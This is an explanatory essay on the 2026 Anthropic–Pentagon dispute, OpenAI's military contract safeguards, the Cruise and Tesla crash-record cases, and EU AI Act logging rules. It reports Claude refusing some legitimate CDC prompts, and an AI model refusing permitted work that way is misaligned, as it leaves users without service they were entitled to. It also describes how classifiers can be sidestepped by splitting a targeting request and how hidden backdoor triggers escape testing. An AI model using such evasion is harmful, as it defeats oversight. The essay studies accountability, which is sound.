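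That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
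| 9 January | Defence secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth orders its designation as a supply chain risk; OpenAI reaches its own agreement |
| 2 March | OpenAI announces stricter wording on surveillance |
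| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Claude removed within 180 days |

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with either the designation or the Defense Production Act, which the government could use to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation implies that Claude is dangerous, while compelling the company to supply it implies that it is indispensable. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here."

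In his 27 February announcement, Hegseth also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this.

### What OpenAI's terms could stop

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also published some of the contract's wording and described the accompanying technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates. These include *classifiers*, programs that label a request or an answer as allowed or forbidden.

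| Term | What it could stop | What it could only reveal | What OpenAI could do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud-only deployment | Use on a device without a connection | Nothing by itself | Cut off the service |
| Classifiers | Requests they recognise as forbidden | Suspicious patterns across many requests | Tighten the filter, complain or cut off the service |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Misuse that needs their help | Projects they get to see | Raise it with officials or cleared managers |
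| Permitted uses and fixed legal standards | Nothing, if officials ignore them | Nothing by themselves | Negotiate, sue or terminate |

A classifier can use only the information that passes through the model. The contract's surveillance clauses depend on who the people being surveilled are and why the government wants their records, but the user need not mention either. A request to summarise 500 people's phone records looks much the same whether they live in Ohio or abroad.

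Wrongly blocked requests would trouble the Pentagon more. Suppose, for illustration, that military users send a million requests a day, that 1,000 of them break the rules, and that the classifiers flag 95% of those and 1% of the rest. They would flag 950 forbidden requests and 9,990 permitted ones. If OpenAI blocked everything flagged, it would refuse about ten legitimate requests for each forbidden one. If its cleared staff reviewed the flagged requests instead, they would have nearly 11,000 to read every day. Any filter strict enough to stop rare misuse will also stop some lawful work.

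OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers may notice things that a classifier cannot, because they may learn how an answer will be used. However, the Pentagon controls which projects they see, and secrecy law limits whom they can tell. A researcher who saw forbidden surveillance could report it to an inspector general, but might be prosecuted for telling a newspaper.

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract's weapons clause prohibits the system from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract cites a 2023 Pentagon directive, which sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If the rules let a weapon fire without a person's approval, the clause would not prevent OpenAI's model from directing it.

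The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives the directive's date, which supports this reading. But it also mentions "applicable DoD directives" without a date, and a government lawyer could argue that this phrase includes future directives.

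The addition of 2 March improved the surveillance terms. The original clause prohibited monitoring Americans' private information only if the monitoring was "unconstrained". The new wording prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This matters because an agency can often lawfully buy data that it would need a warrant to seize. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The ban still covers only intentional surveillance, so a programme that incidentally collected Americans' data while spying abroad might not breach it.

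### Does the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on an *edge device*, a computer in the field such as the one inside a drone. This is right for a weapon that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio, but less convincing for one that can stay connected.

A message takes about 20 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away and back, and a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves one metre in that time. Radio links add some delay, and the model may need two seconds to answer, during which the drone moves 100 metres. A model this slow could not steer the drone in its last moments, but it would be fast enough to choose a building or a parked vehicle as the target. Simpler software on board could then guide the drone to it.

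The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how a model like Claude could identify a military target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met and launch the strike. All three steps could happen on a distant server.

Amodei dismissed the arrangement in a memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published in early March. He called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and some of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He was not neutral, since his company had just lost its government business while OpenAI gained some. In the passages that the Northern District of California quotes, he criticizes the safeguards in general, not the claim about edge devices.

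Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI answers the question about autonomous weapons by pointing to its classifiers, its staff, the contract and existing law as well as the cloud. Together these make its claim more plausible, but the claim is then no longer a guarantee that follows from the architecture. The main benefit of the cloud is that OpenAI can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. If a targeting system sent thousands of similar requests that listed coordinates and asked for a yes or no, OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing. It would have a poorer chance if an officer asked for an "analysis" of a list of sites and another program turned the answer into orders.

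### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Anthropic had far less control over Claude Gov. It gave the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to sworn declarations that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the customer's promise to follow the two prohibitions, and had no direct way to check whether the Pentagon did.

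The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but in a second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summary judgment briefs, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version, and that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

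This later argument is stronger, because a developer can influence a model it has delivered without a back door, by training behaviour into the weights beforehand. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and these refusals remain when the model runs on somebody else's computers. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one incident in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

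Anthropic replied that it cannot update Claude the way companies patch ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Testing is good at finding common problems. If Claude wrongly refused 0.03% of realistic military prompts, testing it on 10,000 such prompts would have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one refusal.

A hidden trigger is different, because it shows up only if a tester happens to include it. Attestation would not reveal it either.

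However, the same is true of every supplier's models, including OpenAI's. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government also decides whether to install a new version, and it offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. The remaining difference between the suppliers was whether the Pentagon trusted them.

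### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth issued two designations against Anthropic, each under a separate law, as the company noted in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Petitions against designations under the second law must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued there and in California on the same day, 9 March.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
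| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the military's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on federal purchasing |
| Who has to pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fair procedure | Violated, because Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Satisfied by prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
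| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, such as malicious code, and found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would attempt it. In her view, an IT supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

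She also found that the Pentagon had not followed its own procedure. The law requires it to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. The regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the stated reasons looked like a pretext because officials had prepared them after Hegseth announced the outcome. Her ruling also covered Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

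Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the exclusion. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, the occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users, and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. He wrote that these left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended."

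The two courts treated that dispute very differently. Lin noted that it consisted of an unnamed Anthropic executive questioning the use in a conversation with another software supplier. The record did not show what the objection was or that anyone had tried to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The statutes explain some of the difference. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas § 3252 requires an adversary who may "otherwise subvert" a system, which suggests hostility more clearly. But Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat. The statutes also don't easily explain the differing free speech findings, because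 the judges disagreed about why the government had acted.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, she had accused Hegseth of "spectacular overreach", Law & Crime reported.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case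 Next?*, 2026).

If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot order those contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. Agencies also cannot carry out Trump's wider ban.

### The same control, seen by the customer

A vendor's promise to prevent misuse is more believable if the vendor can block it, but a military customer has reason to fear that ability. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have to wait for a company's permission. Governments whose AI chips needed someone else's key to keep running would have a similar worry.

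*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon on this ground. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is an advocacy group, and Thayer filed a brief on the government's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a reasonable basis for choosing another supplier, which Lin would have allowed, but it doesn't explain why contractors should stop using Claude for unrelated work.

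At the May hearing, Katsas set aside the worry about a real-time kill switch and said the Pentagon was still concerned because "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, focused more on trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

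By these standards, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried the Pentagon more than Anthropic's, but the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms on the day it punished Anthropic. If OpenAI describes its arrangement correctly, the company runs the safeguards itself, can change its classifiers while the military is using the models, and can withdraw the service. Anthropic could not do any of these things with Claude Gov.

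The Pentagon may have treated the two companies differently because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", so its controls enforce limits that the Pentagon had already accepted. This fits the D.C. majority's view that Anthropic lost its place for refusing an essential term. Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of a critic, could also explain the difference, and it better accounts for the attempt to cut off Anthropic's private business. On either explanation, technical control was not the decisive difference between the two companies.

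OpenAI could face the same treatment if its classifiers blocked a lawful military request, because a future defence secretary could cite the D.C. ruling and call that a supply chain risk too. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that contractors face this kind of uncertainty.

The Pentagon could ease the distrust by logging its use of a model and having an outside party, such as its inspector general or a congressional committee, hold the log. The vendor then could not interrupt an operation, and officials could not quietly delete the evidence. OpenAI's published terms include no such arrangement, and the log would help only if its holders were willing to confront the Pentagon.

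### Could a vendor walk away?

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. Running the models in the cloud makes termination easier to enforce, because OpenAI could stop answering requests. Anthropic had no way to switch off a delivered copy of Claude, so if it had ended its contract, it would have had to rely on the Pentagon to stop using the model.

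A vendor can penalize a customer by terminating a contract only if the customer loses something as a result. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, although he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon loses little if a competitor can take over within weeks. It loses more if replacing a model takes the full 180 days it allowed itself for removing Claude, but it is then also more tempted to force the vendor to stay. In his announcement, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out.

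The vendor has more to lose. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its two-year agreement. That estimate is from a party to the lawsuit, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company in alarm. OpenAI would have to consider a similar reaction before it accused the Pentagon of a breach. (Accounts differ on how far the Pentagon went with its own contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states that it cancelled them, whereas government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not ended.)

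Courts can give a vendor some protection. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government appealed without seeking an emergency stay. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. A company that sues the US government over a contract can usually win only money, not an order to stop a use the contract forbids.

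Anthropic had unusually good evidence in its California lawsuit because Trump and Hegseth had announced their reasons on social media. If an agency secretly used a model to monitor Americans, the proof would probably be classified, and the vendor might never learn that it had grounds to sue.

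## Crash records held by Cruise and Tesla

A person hurt by an automated car may also struggle to prove what happened, because the company they want to sue often has the only full record of the crash. In 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), had video of one of its cars dragging a woman along a San Francisco street but left the dragging out of its reports to regulators. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it did not have data the car had sent it minutes after the collision. Both disputes were about whether the company would produce its genuine record, and neither involved a forged one.

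### What a car records and what its maker has to report

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which records speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. US law treats those data as the property of the car's owner. An automated car also records what its cameras saw and how its software interpreted the scene, and the manufacturer usually controls these files. After a crash, a Tesla's computer gathers them into a package called a *snapshot*, compresses it and sends it to the company, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). Cruise's cars sent a short clip within minutes, but Cruise had to bring the car back to its premises to get the full recording.

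Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes involving cars that drive themselves or cars that steer and control their speed while a driver watches. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, the version of the rule in force in 2023 required a company to report within one day of learning of a crash, update the report on the tenth day, and include a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash.

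In June 2025, NHTSA relaxed the rule to give companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Makers of self-driving cars report less serious crashes monthly. The company still writes the description and has to attach the recording only if NHTSA asks for it.

### The San Francisco collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before it stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

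Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anybody until 6:28. An engineer had already worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this at 3:45 in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 employees had been told before the company briefed officials that day.

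Cruise's leaders had spent the night trying to correct news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. They decided not to tell the press about the dragging. Staff continued to tell reporters that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior members of the communications team knew this was wrong.

| Regulator | What Cruise told it on 3 October | When it received the full video |
| --- | --- | --- |
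| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging did not play properly, then a written report that omitted it | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A meeting with a video that, according to the DMV, ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | A phone call describing an immediate stop | 19 October |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions afterwards. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". When the connection failed, nobody mentioned that movement. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging then drafted the written report and sent it for approval to lawyers who knew about it. Cruise repeated the account in its ten-day report and said there were no updates. NHTSA did not get a written description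 of the dragging until 3 November.

Nobody kept a reliable record of the briefings. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video for the DMV, but the firm's forensic review could not establish which file they had shown. The firm concluded that the employees had probably played the full video or tried to, though it had not interviewed any regulators. Cruise employees also said the CPUC had declined an offer to see the video, but the commission's analyst declared that Cruise had neither shown nor offered any video (CPUC, 2023).

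According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. NHTSA had a copy of the video by then, and San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials had watched it on 3 October. Once several other agencies had seen the video, Cruise could not keep the dragging from the DMV for long, whether or not anyone intended to hide it.

### What the omission cost Cruise

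| Date | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls all 950 of its cars to update their software |
| 20 June 2024 | The CPUC accepts a settlement with a $112,500 penalty |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA's consent order imposes a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of regular reporting |
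| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution |
| December 2024 | GM stops funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the injured woman a reported $8 million (SFist, 2024). GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis.

The CPUC penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, so each extra day cost the company very little. Claims Journal (2024) describes $7,500 a day as the maximum, but it is the maximum under only one of the available provisions. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) also cited a law that allows up to $100,000 per offence, which would have come to $1.5 million over the same period.

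The permit suspensions hurt Cruise far more, and the DMV imposed them in only 22 days without going to court, much as a browser can expel a certificate authority. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. But the DMV found both that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that its cars were unsafe, so it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. GM blamed its later withdrawal on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition, so the omission can't fully explain that decision either.

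Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but no evidence that employees had deliberately misled regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The CPUC's rule against misleading the commission doesn't require proof of intent, so it is easier to enforce against a company that holds the emails that could show intent as well as the crash data.

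The CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation and relied on the report that Cruise had paid for. NHTSA's order led Cruise to review its earlier crash reports, and Cruise found four more that lacked necessary details. All four were about low-speed crashes without serious injuries.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

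Within about three minutes, the car had sent its snapshot to Tesla, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre about two months after the crash. A technician there gave him some files and said they were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the computer that contained the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding contrary evidence.

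The plaintiffs tried for years to get the data from Tesla. In 2024 they recovered the computers from the police and hired an independent hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. That October he examined a copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found key data marked for deletion, as well as proof that Tesla had received the snapshot.

Tesla said it had looked for the data but couldn't find them. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and told the jury that Tesla had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody had probably deleted the copy on the company's servers, but Smith told the jury that Tesla had discovered that it had the data. The two accounts seem to conflict. The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of deliberate deception. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent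 but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

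Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and Tesla had told him in the car's manual to stay in control. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) also argued that the car met every industry standard of the time and that Florida law therefore ruled out punitive damages.

The two sides also disagree about how much Tesla would owe if it loses on those points. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla applies the limit to its own share of the compensatory damages, which would bring the total to about $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs apply it to the whole $129 million, which would put the limit at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

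Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the company there in July. So did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The US Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

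#### Did Tesla pay for the missing data?

According to Tesla's motion, Bloom ruled that the company's conduct after the crash was too remote from the injuries to justify punitive damages, so the $243 million was not formally a penalty for how Tesla handled the data. But a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a "significant impact" on the jury, and Tesla asked for a new trial partly because jurors had heard about it.

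The official sanction was the cost of recovering the data, which is a weak deterrent. If a missing record lowers a company's chance of losing a $243 million case by ten percentage points, its absence is worth about $24 million to the company, probably far more than the other side's search would cost. Federal judges can go further and tell jurors to assume that missing electronic data would have hurt the company. But they must first find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the data, and the company holds most of the evidence about its intent.

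Companies can also take a long time to comply with court orders to disclose evidence. In a different Florida case, a state judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two disclosure orders from 2023, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages in July 2025, 22 months after the first order.

### Drivers who trick the attention monitor

Autopilot requires drivers to watch the road, but they have their own reasons to get around this control, such as reading messages or resting their arms on a long trip. Older versions checked attention mainly by sensing whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel, while newer ones also use a camera that watches the driver's face. In the Benavides case, the driver had repeatedly triggered inattention warnings, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over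 Autopilot Defects*.

Some companies sold devices that made the car behave as though the driver's hands were on the wheel. In June 2018, NHTSA ordered the seller of one, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop marketing and selling it in the United States. An agency can find a seller more easily than thousands of buyers. But similar products kept appearing online, and drivers can also use household objects to get the same effect.

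In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings and to suspend Autopilot's steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after learning of crashes in cars that had received it. The agency also noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Those crashes don't prove that the update had no effect. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and Tesla holds that record.

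The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published a more direct test in 2024. It lent Teslas to 14 people for a month each and recorded what they did. Warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded fell by 64% after the first week. The drivers had learned to respond in time, but they kept doing other things between warnings. The researchers concluded that reminders change behaviour but do not necessarily make people more attentive. The study had only 14 drivers and no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show how many crashes the warnings prevent.

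### Giving an outsider a copy or a hash

As soon as an automated car finished recording crash data, it could send a hash of the data to an outside log, perhaps run by NHTSA or an insurer, and get back a signed receipt. The log would need little storage. American police record roughly six million crashes a year, and 32-byte hashes for all of them would take up less than 200 megabytes.

Cruise did not alter its video, so a hash alone would have changed little. A log that also recorded the file's length would have been more useful, because a DMV official who had seen a shorter clip would then have known to ask for the rest of the 45-second recording. A hash would not have shown which file Cruise played at the meeting, and it would not have fixed the company's written report, which omitted the dragging.

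It would have helped more to send the car's full video to all three regulators as soon as it was ready, because a bad internet connection at a briefing would then not have mattered. Somebody would still have had to watch the video, though. NHTSA received it within hours and learned of the dragging from it, but an agency that received thousands of recordings a month might not watch one whose accompanying report described a simple collision.

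In the Tesla case, a hash would have been useful mainly as proof that the data existed. The police and the family could have learned within days that the car had sent Tesla a snapshot, instead of proving it five and a half years later. They could then have asked a court to order Tesla to preserve the snapshot. But data can't be reconstructed from a hash, so if Tesla had erased all its copies, they would have needed one held outside the company.

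Neither would have settled who was at fault, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same recovered data. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph, or 91 feet a second, that was about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. A driver looking at the floor could have done little with a warning that late, although automatic braking might have slowed the car considerably before the crash. Smith argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him that the road was ending. The jury had to decide what the driver and the manufacturer each should have done.

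The manufacturer would still decide what goes into the file, since it writes the car's software. It could leave out a sensor reading or fail to send a hash. Missing entries would be easier to notice than an undeclared AI training run, because a serious crash leaves a damaged car and usually a police report. Investigators could compare the police reports with the log and ask why a car had no receipt. A legislature could also let courts presume against a company that had no receipt, much as new European liability rules do when a defendant withholds evidence.

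Keeping copies of crash records outside the manufacturer creates a privacy risk. The copies can show where people travelled, the faces of passers-by and, in Cruise's case, a badly injured woman. One compromise would be to encrypt the copy and split the key between, say, the car's owner and a court. The manufacturer then could not destroy the evidence, and the organisation storing it could not watch it.

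The need for such a copy may be growing. The hacker who found the Benavides data told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla is tightening access to its cars' crash records, and that he could not extract them from a similar wreck today. Stronger protection helps owners who worry about thieves or spies, but it would leave lawyers for the families of future crash victims dependent on whatever records Tesla finds on its own servers.

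## European duties to keep and disclose logs

In both crash cases, injured people depended on records that the company held. Two European laws are meant to reduce this imbalance. The AI Act will require companies to keep logs of certain AI systems and show them to regulators, or face fines. The new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to hand over evidence. Neither law requires companies to keep logs in a form they cannot alter.

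### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The logging duties cover *high-risk* AI systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances, and AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The company that develops a system is its *provider*, and an organisation that uses it is a *deployer*.

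Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system has become dangerous or changed substantially, and monitor how it works in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. Other providers have more discretion. If a hiring tool recorded that it ranked 400 applicants at 10:15 but not the basis for the ranking, its provider would have to persuade a regulator that this was enough.

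Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Data protection law may require a company to delete personal data sooner. A provider must give a regulator access to the logs if the regulator makes a reasoned request, but these articles give no such right to a rejected applicant or an injured patient.

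### No protection against the log's owner

The Act doesn't require hashes, signatures or an outside copy of the logs. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by unauthorised third parties, but a provider is not a third party to its own log. A provider could therefore comply by keeping its logs in an ordinary database that its administrators can edit.

Technical standards may add detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging that was in draft in 2025, covers common logging capabilities and a shared way of describing events. If the Commission formally recognises a European version, regulators will presume that companies following it meet the matching requirements of the Act. But standards are voluntary, so even a strict one would not require every company to keep logs that reveal tampering.

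| Breach | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- |
| Using or selling a prohibited kind of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the logging duties for high-risk systems (Article 99) | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving a regulator incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (Article 99) | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including misleading answers (Article 101) | €15 million or 3% |

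The higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small firms. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for deleting its logs too early, but only €100 million for misleading a regulator about them. A provider that falsified a log would probably also have broken the duty to keep it, so the higher maximum could still apply. But someone would first have to discover the falsification, which is difficult if the log is editable.

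### The 2026 postponement

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| After 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive covers products that enter the market |
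| 2 December 2027 | Logging duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging duties for AI in the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendments also leave a gap for systems sold before these dates. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. That gives companies a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

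Machinery has moved to a separate list, so the EU's machinery law will set equivalent requirements for factory robots, also by August 2028. Cars were already on that list, so Article 12 would not apply directly to a crash in Europe like the Cruise or Tesla one.

### What the AI Office can already do

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have different duties. They must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most advanced models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Article 12 doesn't apply to a model on its own, so the provider has no general duty to log everything the model does.

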